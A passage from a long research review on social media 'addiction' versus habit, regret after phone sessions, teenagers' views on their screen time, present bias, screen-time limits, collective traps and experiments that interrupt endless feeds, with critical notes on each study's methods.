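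The case against the addiction label is that it misdescribes most heavy users and may make them worse off. The main evidence is Anderson and Wood's finding that 18 per cent of Instagram users feel addicted, but only 2 per cent have symptoms of possible addiction. Two per cent of their 380 participants is about eight people, so the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 4 per cent, still far below 18.

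Anderson and Wood think news coverage may contribute to the difference. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that they found 4,383 American news articles from a three-year period containing the phrase "social media addiction" and only 50 containing "social media habit". The comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, since journalists can describe a habit without using that exact phrase.

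The researchers then tested the effect of the label on 824 adult Instagram users. People who first reflected on their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. According to the psychologist Natalia Martín-María, the comparison group answered the same questions without reflecting on anything first. Thinking about heavy use might lower people's sense of control whatever they call it, and a group that reflected on Instagram as a habit would have separated the effect of the label from the effect of reflecting. The researchers also measured feelings straight after the prompt, so the result doesn't show that years of headlines about addiction make people scroll more.

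Habits and addictions need different treatments, so a wrong diagnosis could also lead to the wrong treatment. Gunschera and colleagues question whether methods borrowed from drug treatment, such as complete abstinence, suit problematic social media use.

The two sides disagree less about how many people are affected than the public argument suggests. Petros Levounis, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, told Kuntz that some people may be addicted in the classic sense, but that "this may be a small group". In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the verdicts, the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi reserves the word "addiction" for the few people who can't stop despite serious impairment. She argues that this precision strengthens the case for holding platforms responsible. It is unclear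 how small the group is among teenagers. Kuntz cites estimates of 5 to 20 per cent, but such figures depend heavily on the questionnaire and the threshold.

The TikTok experiments can't show whether those few people have an addiction like a gambler's. Gunschera and colleagues chose their "addicted" group by a single statement about feeling addicted, and Anderson and Wood's results suggest that most people who agree with such a statement have few symptoms. A better test would give the same task to teenagers in treatment for their social media use, teenagers who use it heavily without distress, and people with gambling disorder, who would work for a chance to gamble.

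## Regret after single sessions of phone use

In the TikTok experiments, people who felt addicted enjoyed the app more than the others. People can still regret something they enjoyed, because regret is the judgement that a different choice would have been better. A girl who laughs at videos until late in the evening may regret it because her homework isn't done. Her regret depends on what the scrolling replaced. Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) therefore asked people which everyday activities they would have preferred to the phone use they regretted.

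People can regret an outcome, such as an hour of dull videos, or the way they chose, such as opening an app without meaning to. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains that regret about the choice grows when people act against their own intentions, because they find such behaviour harder to justify. People also tend to regret actions more in the short term and inaction more in the long term. A survey on the day of a session can measure regret about scrolling, but not how someone will feel years later about a hobby they never took up.

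During a session, the next video appears without effort, while the user has to think of what else to do. A girl who scrolls for 110 minutes instead of doing her homework could watch 440 fifteen-second videos. Each one takes only fifteen seconds from her homework, too little time to get much done. Afterwards, she compares the whole evening with finished homework. Each swipe can seem reasonable even when the total does not, including to someone without present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now. If she has lost track of the time, she can't judge the total at all.

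### A week of surveys after each session

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 Android users aged 18 to 33 about individual sessions of app use. Most were undergraduates, and all used social media for at least about an hour a day. For a week, software on their phones sent them a short survey when they left one of a dozen apps, including Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Participants rated their regret from 1 to 7 and the intention-use gap from 1 (much less time than they had intended) to 7 (much more).

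The researchers analysed 1,445 sessions. Half lasted less than 90 seconds, and the average regret rating was 3.5, slightly below the middle of the scale. About 80 per cent of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person, although that share includes any randomness in how people answered.

The gap predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration did. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap went with 0.76 points more regret, compared with 0.36 points for duration. In a model that included both, the gap's coefficient barely changed, at 0.72, while duration's fell to 0.18. One standard deviation of duration was about 13 minutes, so if two sessions felt as if they overran by the same amount, the model would predict only about 0.18 points more regret after one that lasted 13 minutes longer.

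Schoetensack, Ogden and colleagues (2026) interviewed 150 European adults for *Why we feel regret and guilt about using digital technology*. A 27-year-old Czech woman told them she didn't mind staring at her phone for twenty minutes if she had decided to, but she did mind discovering that she had accidentally spent half an hour on Instagram.

The comparison between gap and duration was not quite fair, though, because the phone recorded the duration, while participants reported both the gap and their regret in the same survey. Someone who already regretted a session might be more inclined to say it had run longer than intended. The researchers also asked about intentions only after the session, and participants may have misremembered them or never had any.

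Duration was also at a disadvantage because a session ended whenever the user closed or switched apps. In about a third of sessions, the previous app was also a social media app, so one long evening of scrolling could count as several short sessions. The gap may still be the better predictor, but the true difference is probably smaller than two to one.

### Sleep, work and predicting regret

If regret depends on what else a person could have been doing, it should be stronger when scrolling displaces something valuable. After adjusting for duration, Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was 0.30 points higher at night (95% interval 0.03 to 0.58), which they attribute to lost sleep. However, they defined night as midnight to 10 a.m., which includes time spent scrolling in bed after waking up. One participant described doing this for several hours.

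Regret was 0.18 points higher after sessions that followed use of a productivity app, such as email or a calendar. The paper's abstract lists this among the findings, but the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.42, so there may be no difference. The productivity category was also loose, since it included the phone's camera and photo gallery.

The interviews support the idea better than this comparison does. Sixteen of the 21 participants discussed their week with the researchers, and they most often attributed regret to sessions in which they were putting off something they had to do. Ahmed and colleagues call this the "escape hatch". The explanation is plausible, but the person already had the task before opening the app, so some of the bad feeling may have come from the task.

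The researchers also tried to predict regret before a session began. They counted a session as regretful if its regret rating was above that person's own median, so a 3 could count for someone who usually answered 2. Their program used information such as the time of day and recent screen time. Its score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen regretful session above a randomly chosen session that wasn't regretful, so guessing would score 0.50. The program scored 0.54 for people it had no earlier data on and 0.73 once it had learned from a person's own sessions. Adding smartwatch data raised these scores only to 0.56 and 0.74.

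Even 0.74 is probably too high. Only five of the 19 people with smartwatch data reached 0.70, and given their scores, the average for all 19 could be at most about 0.73. The program also learned from a random 70 per cent of each person's sessions, including some that took place after the ones it had to predict. Its most useful predictor was the previous day's screen time, which is the same for every session in a day. It could therefore learn from some of Tuesday's sessions that Tuesday was a bad day and apply that to the rest, but an app meant to warn someone on Tuesday morning would not have that information.

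### Which parts of an app people regret

The 2026 study treats each app as a single activity, but earlier researchers had studied the features within apps. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, followed 29 Android users for a week on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk. They recorded which features participants used, and also surveyed and interviewed them. Participants judged a session by what they had got from it, such as news of friends or entertainment, and by what they could have got from doing something else.

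Three patterns led to regret. Posts from accounts people followed encouraged habitual checking, but the new posts soon ran out. Recommended posts next to a feature people used on purpose, such as Instagram's search, distracted them from what they had come to do. Short recommended videos kept them watching for "just a bit more".

These patterns fit the earlier distinction between checking, which resembles an interval schedule, and swiping, which is closer to a ratio schedule. But Cho and colleagues grouped features by the source of their content rather than its predictability, so the results can't establish that unpredictable rewards caused the regret.

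Guo and colleagues recorded phone use in more detail. They studied 17 American adults, 12 of them women, for a week in the summer of 2024. When a participant opened an app during a sampled period, a pop-up appeared with a question about why they had opened it. The phone then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, the participants looked through the day's screenshots and rated their regret about each session. An AI model, GPT-4o, sorted 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by activity. Its labels matched those of human judges about four times in five.

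Across all kinds of phone use, participants most regretted opening an app with no specific goal, followed by opening one to browse social media. They least regretted using the phone to get something done. Within social media, they regretted recommended posts and comment threads most, and messaging least. Guo and colleagues asked about intentions beforehand, so participants who regretted a session couldn't revise their answers afterwards. This makes the study good evidence that intention matters, despite its size. Duration still predicted regret after the researchers accounted for intention and activity.

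The study also tested what happens when people drift from what they opened an app to do. Instagram sessions tended to begin with messages and posts from followed accounts, and recommended posts became more common after about a minute. One participant in the 2026 interviews, who had opened an app to look something up but came across short videos, said, "I'm not here for this, but I ended up getting caught in it."

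| Reason for opening the app and what followed | Sessions | Average regret (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To communicate, and did only that | 46 | 2.87 |
| To communicate, but also did something else | 90 | 3.02 |
| To browse social media | 181 | 3.95 |

Departing from their original goal raised people's regret by only 0.15 points, whereas regret was about a point higher when they set out to browse than when they set out to communicate. Ahmed and colleagues cite this study as evidence that regret is highest when people depart from their original goal, but the averages contradict this. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone who has answered a friend's message may be satisfied with the session overall, even after some browsing.

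Labelling errors could hide part of the effect of drifting. A session counted as pure communication only if the AI model labelled every screenshot as communication, and in a small test the model recognised 15 of 16 messaging screenshots. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would label all ten screenshots of a 50-second chat correctly only about half the time. Many sessions in the "drifted" group may therefore have been ordinary chats, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

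### What ends a scrolling session

If regret grows as a session runs over, people's reasons for stopping matter. In *The Loop and Reasons to Break It*, a 2023 study led from Ulm University in Germany, Rixen, Meinhardt and colleagues asked 46 American adults aged 20 to 73 why they had just left Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit or Twitter. The participants answered 1,064 questionnaires in a week. The table shows some of their reasons as a share of all sessions of the same length.

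| Reason for leaving | Sessions under 1 minute | Sessions over 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unspecified task or being busy | 8% | 20% |
| Boring content | 13% | 13% |
| Deciding they had had enough | 12% | 13% |
| Switching to another app | 11% | 11% |
| Sleep | 3% | 9% |
| Contact with other people | 11% | 6% |
| Nothing new to see | 6% | 3% |
| Finished checking a notification | 8% | 0% |

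Boring or old content ended only about one long session in six. Tasks, people nearby, and needs such as sleep and food together ended 44 per cent. This agrees with the earlier argument that the reason to stop has to come from outside the feed. It also suggests that people might regret long sessions because what ends them is often what they should have been doing. However, people may sometimes have said they were busy because it sounded respectable, and the researchers did not ask about regret.

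In one study, participants rated their mood rather than their regret, on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). After sessions that were mainly scrolling, the estimated average was 3.0, the middle of the scale. Of the five apps, TikTok had the longest sessions, at about eleven and a half minutes, and the best mood ratings. In the 2026 study, however, average regret was highest for TikTok and YouTube. The two studies had different participants, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if people judged the videos when rating their mood and the lost time when rating their regret.

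### When regret begins

A survey after a session can't show whether regret began at the end, halfway through or before the first swipe. Guo and colleagues waited until the evening to ask about regret because they thought people needed time to reflect and immediate answers might be less reliable. This is a sensible way to measure a considered judgement, but it leaves out any earlier doubts. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret ratings were almost unrelated to how long participants waited before answering the survey (ρ = −0.01), so regret doesn't seem to build up over the following hour, although participants chose when to answer.

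Their interviews contain evidence for both early and late regret. Some people lost track of time completely, so they couldn't regret scrolling for too long until they saw the time. One opened her phone to relax before sleep and found that two hours had gone by. Others knew they were scrolling longer than they meant to and carried on. One of them said, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it."

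Participants who were avoiding a task described feeling regret from the start of a session. This contradicts the claim that regret comes only after scrolling, but the evidence is limited because participants were looking back over a week while viewing their own regret ratings. They may have felt the regret only later and misremembered it as present from the start.

Rixen and colleagues describe two earlier studies whose findings also differ. In interviews by Tran and others, many people said that a spell of habitual checking repeatedly ended in disgust, which made them put the phone down. The interviewers called this the "30-Minute Ick Factor". In a laboratory study by Nontasil and Payne, people found scrolling pleasant overall, and fading enjoyment was not why they stopped. In the Ulm study, people who ended a long session because they had had enough rated their mood 3.9 on average, which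 doesn't suggest disgust. But they answered after leaving the app, so relief at having stopped could have improved their mood.

Some people expect the regret and scroll anyway. A 37-year-old Polish man told Schoetensack and colleagues that using a phone doesn't require changing clothes, warming up, washing afterwards, or getting out a guitar and connecting an amplifier. He knew that taking the easy option meant not spending his time quite as he would like. He could think of alternatives, but they took more effort to begin.

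Asking people about regret may also cause them to feel it. In the 2026 study, participants rated an average of 69 sessions each in a week, and having to judge every glance at Instagram may have led them to find fault with it. The pop-up that asked people why they were opening an app could have a similar effect by making them notice that they had no reason. Neither study had a comparison group that answered neutral questions all week and rated its regret only at the end. Such a group would help show how much the questions contribute to regret.

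The European interviews suggest that researchers' questions don't create all of the regret people report. Schoetensack and colleagues didn't ask about regret or guilt, but participants brought up both themselves. The interviewers did ask about the downsides of digital technology, which invites complaints. Participants had also absorbed a good deal of public criticism of it. One British woman enjoyed TikTok in the evening but mentioned that people say it is bad for mental health. Schoetensack and colleagues conclude that people's low opinion of digital leisure contributes to their regret, sometimes more than any harm they have experienced.

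These interviews also come closest to linking regret with unpredictability. Participants complained slightly more about short videos and other fast, unpredictable content with no natural end than about films or television programmes. But the content's speed, unpredictability or lack of an ending could explain the difference, as could participants' view that it was less worthwhile.

Researchers have asked teenagers about their feelings during phone use, but not about regret. *I Just Don't Care Enough To Be Interested*, by Landesman, Yoon and colleagues, followed 25 American teenagers on Instagram for a week. According to HomeWord, surveys about their emotions appeared once every three hours while they were using the app, and each teenager had to answer at least one a day. The researchers' university, the University of Washington (2024), reports that boredom was the dominant feeling. The teenagers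 opened Instagram because they were bored, stayed mostly bored while looking for things to share with friends, and left when they were bored again.

Teenagers who feel bored while scrolling can tell during the session that it isn't very rewarding. Looking through mostly irrelevant posts for an occasional good one also resembles partial reinforcement, but the bored teenagers eventually gave up, as people do with any dull activity. Boredom is also different from regret. A teenager may have much more to regret if she enjoys scrolling when she should be asleep than if she is bored and has nothing better to do.

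In a separate diary study of 57 teenagers with an average age of 16, Yoon, Kim and colleagues found that some used Instagram to escape. Adults in the 2026 study said they most regretted such sessions. We don't know whether teenagers do too, because the session-by-session regret ratings come from small groups of mostly young adults, and the teenagers in these two studies reported their emotions instead.

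## Why adolescents who want to scroll less keep scrolling

The session-by-session ratings of regret came mostly from young adults, but in national surveys, teenagers have been asked more broadly whether they spend too much time on social media. Pew Research Center put this question to 1,391 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2024 (*Teens, Social Media and Mental Health*, 2025). A year later, Faverio, Park and Gottfried asked 1,458 teenagers of the same ages about one app at a time (*Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, 2026).

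| Question | Who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the time you spend on social media too much, too little or about right? (2024) | All teenagers | 45% too much, 49% about right |
| Have you ever chosen to cut back on social media? (2024) | All teenagers | 44% yes |
| Is the time you spend on TikTok too much, too little or about right? (2025) | TikTok users | 28% too much, 63% about right |
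| The same question about Instagram (2025) | Instagram users | 19% too much, 71% about right |
| The same question about Snapchat (2025) | Snapchat users | 19% too much, 67% about right |

The lower figures for 2025 don't mean that teenagers became happier with their use, since someone can think an hour on each of three apps is about right but three hours in total is too much. The 2024 figure also includes the 19 per cent of teenagers who don't use social media. If none of them answered "too much", about 56 per cent of users did.

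The answers also change quickly. The share saying "too much" was 36 per cent in spring 2022, 27 per cent in autumn 2023 and 45 per cent in 2024. The margin of error in 2024 was about three points, so chance can't explain a rise of 18. Part of the rise may come from the order of the questions. In the published 2024 questionnaire, the question about time follows one about what most harms teenagers' mental health, and the most common answer to that was "social media".

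Teenagers could truthfully say they had cut back whether they halved their use last year and are now content or gave up after two days. Among those who said they spent too much time on social media, 49 per cent had cut back at some point, compared with 41 per cent of those satisfied with their time. Since 45 per cent of all teenagers said they spent too much time, about 22 per cent of all teenagers had cut back at some point and still thought they spent too much time. They come closest to wanting to scroll less and scrolling anyway. About as many thought they spent too much time but had never cut back.

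Girls were more likely than boys to have cut back on social media (48 per cent compared with 40 per cent) and to say they spent too much time on TikTok (33 per cent compared with 23 per cent). Parents were more critical than their children, and 44 per cent of parents of TikTok users thought their teenager spent too much time on the app.

Teenagers can also believe an app harms them without saying they use it too much. Of the TikTok users, 37 per cent said the app hurt their sleep, so at least 9 per cent of users believed this but didn't say they spent too much time on it. Perhaps they thought the videos were worth it. About 69 per cent of users described their experience on TikTok as mostly positive, and 3 per cent as mostly negative.

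The Survey Center on American Life (2026) found that American teenagers aged 13 to 17 spend an average of at least 2.8 hours a day on social media. In Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), roughly one in five said they were on TikTok and YouTube almost constantly. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that more of them watched short videos daily than did any other activity it measured. For most types of media, far more young people used them than enjoyed them "a lot". Mild enjoyment is a good enough reason to watch something free, so this gap is not necessarily evidence of wanting without liking.

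Adults have similar complaints. Seven in ten Americans under 30 say they spend too much time on their smartphones, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of Americans say they spend too much time on their smartphone* (Anderson, 2026). In the same survey, 45 per cent of all adults had tried to cut back in the past 12 months. These figures aren't directly comparable with the teenagers' because smartphones have many uses besides social media.

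None of these questions measures regret, which is a judgement about a particular choice. "Too much time" is a judgement about a total, and a teenager may pick it up from a parent or teacher. A wish that an app didn't exist also concerns other people's use. A boy might wish nobody had invented Snapchat because his friends would then meet in person more often, yet not regret any message he has sent on it.

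### How present bias reverses a plan

Many people plan to scroll less tomorrow and then scroll as much as before. Economists often explain such reversals by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now. Suppose an evening of scrolling gives a girl 5 units of enjoyment but reduces her enjoyment the next day by 7 units, because she is tired and hasn't finished her homework. Suppose also that she counts anything that happens after today at 0.6 of its full value. The day before, she counts the gain as 3 and the loss as 4.2, so she plans not to scroll. On the evening itself, she counts the gain as 5 and the loss still as 4.2, so she scrolls.

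| When she judges the evening | Enjoyment | Cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The day before | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | −1.2 |
| In the moment | 5 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | +0.8 |
| The day after | 5 | 7 | −2 |

The day before, both the enjoyment and the downside are still in the future, so she discounts them equally and scrolling looks like a loss. In the moment, she discounts only the downside, so she scrolls. The last row assumes that she gives past enjoyment its full value when she looks back. If she forgets how much fun she had, the evening looks even worse.

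She scrolls only if 5 is greater than 7 times the weight she gives to later costs, so someone with a weaker bias, meaning a weight above 5/7 (about 0.71), would leave the phone alone. If the whole cost came at the same moment as the enjoyment, she would compare 5 with 7 and stop, however strong her bias.

A feed divides an adolescent's evening into many small choices. Suppose it consists of 100 videos, each of which gives her 0.05 units of benefit now and takes away 0.07 tomorrow. In the moment, she discounts tomorrow's loss to 0.042, so watching the next video always seems to leave her 0.008 better off. Even if she planned in advance to scroll less, she has 100 chances to break that plan.

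This arithmetic is the same whether the 5 units come from a steady supply of fairly good videos or from a few brilliant ones that appear at random. Unpredictability might make the feed more enjoyable or more absorbing, but present bias could keep her scrolling without it.

Present bias also can't explain by itself why regret comes as a surprise, because surprise requires a wrong prediction. If the girl knows how she'll weigh things at nine o'clock, she can work out in the afternoon that she'll scroll tonight and regret it tomorrow. She might then leave her phone in the kitchen.

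She could underestimate her own present bias. If she expects to give tomorrow a weight of 0.9 tonight, she predicts that scrolling will seem worth 5 − 6.3 = −1.3 to her, so she sees no need to take precautions. She could also underestimate the harm. If she thinks it will be 4 rather than 7, scrolling looks worthwhile even without present bias, and she regrets it once she learns the real figure. The adults who lost track of two hours seem to have made a wrong prediction. The Polish man who picked up his phone even though he knew he wasn't spending his time as he would like is a better example of present bias without a wrong prediction.

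### Paying people to stop and letting them set limits

People who know they are present-biased should be willing to restrict their future choices. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used this idea in an experiment, which they described in *Digital Addiction* (2021) and again, with updates, in a 2026 policy brief of the same name. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook advertisements. The participants, whose average age was 34, installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the researchers together called social media, but it didn't cover TikTok.

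One randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used these apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39 per cent less. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using them for 12 minutes a day less, about a fifth of the original effect.

Allcott and colleagues call this habit formation, which in economics means that using something today increases its use later. The term covers more than habitual checking. A participant might also have used social media less after the payments because she had taken up running or found that she didn't miss Facebook.

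Another randomly chosen group got a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect only the following day, so participants set it while the temptation was in the future. This matches the first row of the table, where scrolling looks like a loss. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, yet 89 per cent of the group used it. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. The reduction didn't fade, as it would have if it had depended on the tool's novelty.

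Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. A person without self-control problems would have no reason to pay for it, since she could close the app herself, so even 20 cents a day is some evidence of such problems. However, some participants may have valued the tool for other reasons, such as curiosity about their screen time or a wish to help the researchers.

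Some users of the tool could extend a limit immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. According to the theory, a wait should lead people to judge a request for extra time more as they would have the day before, because part of the enjoyment is delayed too. The built-in limits on most phones allow an immediate override, so people make the decision while the temptation is strongest.

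The researchers then combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit formation, accounted for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is less direct than the other figures because no participant had their self-control problems removed. It depends on the model's assumptions about how people choose, and it is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced. Some gap is to be expected, since people can set a limit too high or not set one at all.

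Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Typical users are therefore a poor basis for conclusions about users in serious difficulty, and vice versa.

Participants in the experiment also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, which can create a gap between intended and actual use. Allcott and colleagues concluded that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to habit formation. The demand for limits shows that people are at least partly aware of these problems, and most seem to foresee some but not all of their overuse.

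When participants cut their use, their scores on a scale of addiction-like behaviour improved, but their wellbeing rose by only 0.09 standard deviations with payments and 0.04 with limits. The increase with limits wasn't statistically significant, and neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. The researchers estimated the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks. They point out that people can get a lot of value from a product even when they use it more than they want to.

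No one under 18 took part in the study by Allcott and colleagues. The main effects were similar among participants under 30, but their average age was 24, and 14-year-olds may scroll for different reasons. Allcott and colleagues suspect that young people have greater self-control problems. They also suggest that limits may be less useful to adolescents, who may not yet have settled preferences about how much social media is good for them. The surveys give some reason to doubt this, since many teenagers think they spend too much time on social media and many have cut back. But it is easier to say in a survey that you use social media too much than to set a limit that stops you.

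The experiment also did not change the feeds. It can show that people use social media more than they would choose in advance, but not whether autoplay, recommended videos or unpredictable rewards cause the extra use.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

People may also keep using an app they would rather be without for reasons other than a lack of self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students, all 18 or older, to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students considered leaving alone, leaving when others on their campus would also get an offer to leave, and a shutdown for all participating students, including themselves. The researchers' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the average answers of current users.

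| Choice | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Leave when others also get an offer to leave | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user. Being on TikTok with everyone else is then worth −$24, and being the only one to leave is worth −$79. One student can't remove TikTok from the whole campus, and staying is $55 better than leaving alone. So the student stays and, by the usual standards of economics, appears to benefit from TikTok. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

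A student can be in this trap without having any present bias. She could think it over calmly the day before and still decide to open the app, because staying away would cut her off from her friends. A screen-time limit wouldn't help her. She might not regret opening the app either, since leaving without her friends would have been worse.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted a joint shutdown why they stayed. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok. Teenagers' reasons for using the apps differ in a similar way. In the survey by Faverio and colleagues, 55 per cent of teenage Instagram users said keeping up with friends and family was a major reason, compared with 33 per cent of teenage TikTok users. Fear of missing out therefore explains checking on friends better than it explains watching videos by strangers.

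Fear of missing out doesn't explain the prices so well. If it were the main source of the trap, students should have offered more to get rid of Instagram than TikTok, but they offered four times as much to get rid of TikTok. Perhaps TikTok's users also wanted help with self-control, which a shutdown would provide. A student who can't resist the app at night might pay to have it switched off whether or not her friends were on it. The researchers could test this by asking what students would pay for a strict limit on their own account alone.

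When asked directly whether they would rather live in a world without the platform, 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33 per cent of TikTok users. The order was reversed in the shutdown question, where 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on their platform. The researchers report that users' answers to the two questions are strongly correlated, but the share of users who seem to be in a trap depends a good deal on which question is asked.

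Part of the difference may be due to the gap between a four-week break on one campus and a world without TikTok. Someone might enjoy a quiet month with her friends and want the app back afterwards. She would also miss less during a shared break if everyone moved to another app. In a later experiment, reported in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more when all users would leave TikTok at once than when only one person would. Students may therefore have offered money for a shutdown partly because they liked the idea of gathering somewhere else.

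Another objection is that the students may have had too little at stake to think hard about their answers. The researchers told them that some of their choices could have real financial consequences, which gives people a reason to answer honestly, but in his registry entry for the project (2025), Bursztyn describes the TikTok scenarios as "hypothetical". The joint shutdown would also go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. A student who thought there was a 1 per cent chance of this would still have no reason to exaggerate her answer, but exaggerating it by $20 would lose her at most 20 cents on average.

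Students may also have given the answers they considered respectable, since they had probably heard many times that TikTok is bad for them. When the researchers asked the same kind of question about map apps, only 5 per cent wanted a world without them. That rules out a general dislike of phone apps, but few people disapprove of map apps, so the answers about TikTok could still reflect public criticism.

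These objections affect the dollar amounts more than the basic finding. Users wanted less money to leave TikTok when others might leave too, as you'd expect if its value depends partly on who else is there. People who didn't use TikTok were even more eager for a shutdown, and 83 per cent would pay something for one. The researchers caution that children's preferences may differ from those of college students. Missing out might matter more to a 14-year-old whose whole class is on Snapchat, but finding out would require a study of that age group.

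### A feed that learns from impulsive choices

Besides users' own present bias and fear of missing out, a recommender system can add to the problem because it learns what to show from what people do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled this mathematically. In their model, a user sometimes continues on impulse and sometimes considers whether continuing is worthwhile. The platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

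In a simplified example with invented numbers, a girl opens an app with ten videos she would still think worth watching the next day. Each is worth 3 to her, minus 1 for the time it takes. Later videos take the same time but are worth nothing to her on reflection, so each leaves her 1 worse off. After every video, there is a chance p that she swipes on impulse. Otherwise she stops to think, and closes the app if the good videos have run out. On average, she watches p/(1 − p) videos beyond the ten good ones.

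| Feed | Worthwhile videos | Chance of an impulsive swipe | Average videos watched | Value on reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| Much more tempting | 10 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| Better | 18 | 0.5 | 19 | 35 |

Suppose the company tests the "more tempting" feed and the "better" feed on two groups of users. Both raise the average session from 11 videos to 19, so they are equally good by viewing time. But the more tempting feed lowers the value to the girl from 19 to 11, while the better feed raises it to 35. If temptation is easier to increase than quality, a system that maximises viewing time will mostly increase temptation. This gives lawmakers an argument for limiting how far platforms may rank videos by viewing time.

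In the model, if the chance of an impulsive swipe rises from 0.95 to 0.96, the girl watches 24 extra videos and the session is worth −4. If she foresees this, she won't open the app. Viewing time would therefore rise with each change the company made to increase impulsive swiping, then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare this to going cold turkey. But a user who underestimates her impulsiveness, as Allcott's participants did, would keep opening the app after it had stopped being worthwhile for her.

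The model shows that a company can't assume longer sessions mean happier users, even if it means well. It doesn't show that a feed has to cater to users' impulses, because real platforms have information that the platform in the model lacks. They can ask users whether a video was worth their time, count the people who press "not interested", and see who deletes the app.

A critic could also object to counting only how much the girl values the videos on reflection. If she laughed at the nine extra videos, she enjoyed them at the time, and the next morning she may undervalue fun that is already over. The same objection applies to present bias, because economists usually treat the plan made in advance as what the person really wants. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a single late night, but less so for a teenager who makes the same plan every day, breaks it every evening and would gladly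 accept help in keeping it.

The paper is theoretical and contains no data on adolescents or anyone else, and its theory doesn't depend on a variable-ratio schedule. Unpredictable rewards might be one of the things that make an impulsive swipe more likely, along with autoplay or a very funny video. Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to tell which features exploit impulse. People use an addictive feature in the moment but would turn it down if they chose in advance, whereas they would choose a merely engaging feature both times. An experimenter could ask teenagers in the afternoon whether they want autoplay on that evening, and ask them again at ten o'clock, when the next video is about to start.

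## Experiments that change or remove feed features

Experiments give the most direct evidence of whether a design feature such as autoplay makes people watch longer. An experimenter can turn autoplay off for a randomly chosen half of a group and change nothing else. If that half then watches less than the other, the change is the most likely reason. Surveys and phone logs can't isolate autoplay's effect in this way, because people who leave it on may differ from those who turn it off. But such experiments are hard to run from outside a company. A university team can't rebuild TikTok, so it usually adds something, such as a pop-up or a delay, and leaves the feature itself in place.

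### Interrupting an endless feed

Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, compared three ways of interrupting infinite scroll. For seven days, 104 American and British adults, aged 37 on average, used Android phones with a tracking app. After someone had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes straight, the app randomly triggered one of three interruptions: a dismissible pop-up with a suggestion to stop, black spots that gradually covered the screen, or vibrations that grew stronger and more frequent. The spots and vibrations took three and a half minutes to reach full strength.

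| Interruption | Median time until scrolling stopped | Average rating (0 to 1) | Ratings dropped among people who took longer than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pop-up | 7 seconds | 0.48 | 62 seconds |
| Vibration | 28 seconds | 0.42 | 66 seconds |
| Black spots | 56 seconds | 0.39 | 163 seconds |

The rating combined satisfaction, usefulness and similar judgements. On average, the pop-up stopped people faster and kept them more content, although Meinhardt and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. They also recommend explicit prompts for people who struggle to regulate themselves. The stopping times support this for people with low self-control, who responded faster to the pop-up than to the vibration. For impulsive people, the support comes from their ratings, since the pop-up's speed advantage over the vibration was largest among the least impulsive.

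Every long session included an interruption, so the study can't show directly how many people would have stopped anyway. But half stopped within seven seconds, compared with only about 1 per cent if people had otherwise stopped at random, after ten more minutes on average. The pop-up probably caused most of those stops, but the payments may have contributed. Participants earned 50p for each questionnaire, which appeared only when they stopped after an interruption, so they had a reason to scroll for 15 minutes and then stop as soon as they saw the pop-up.

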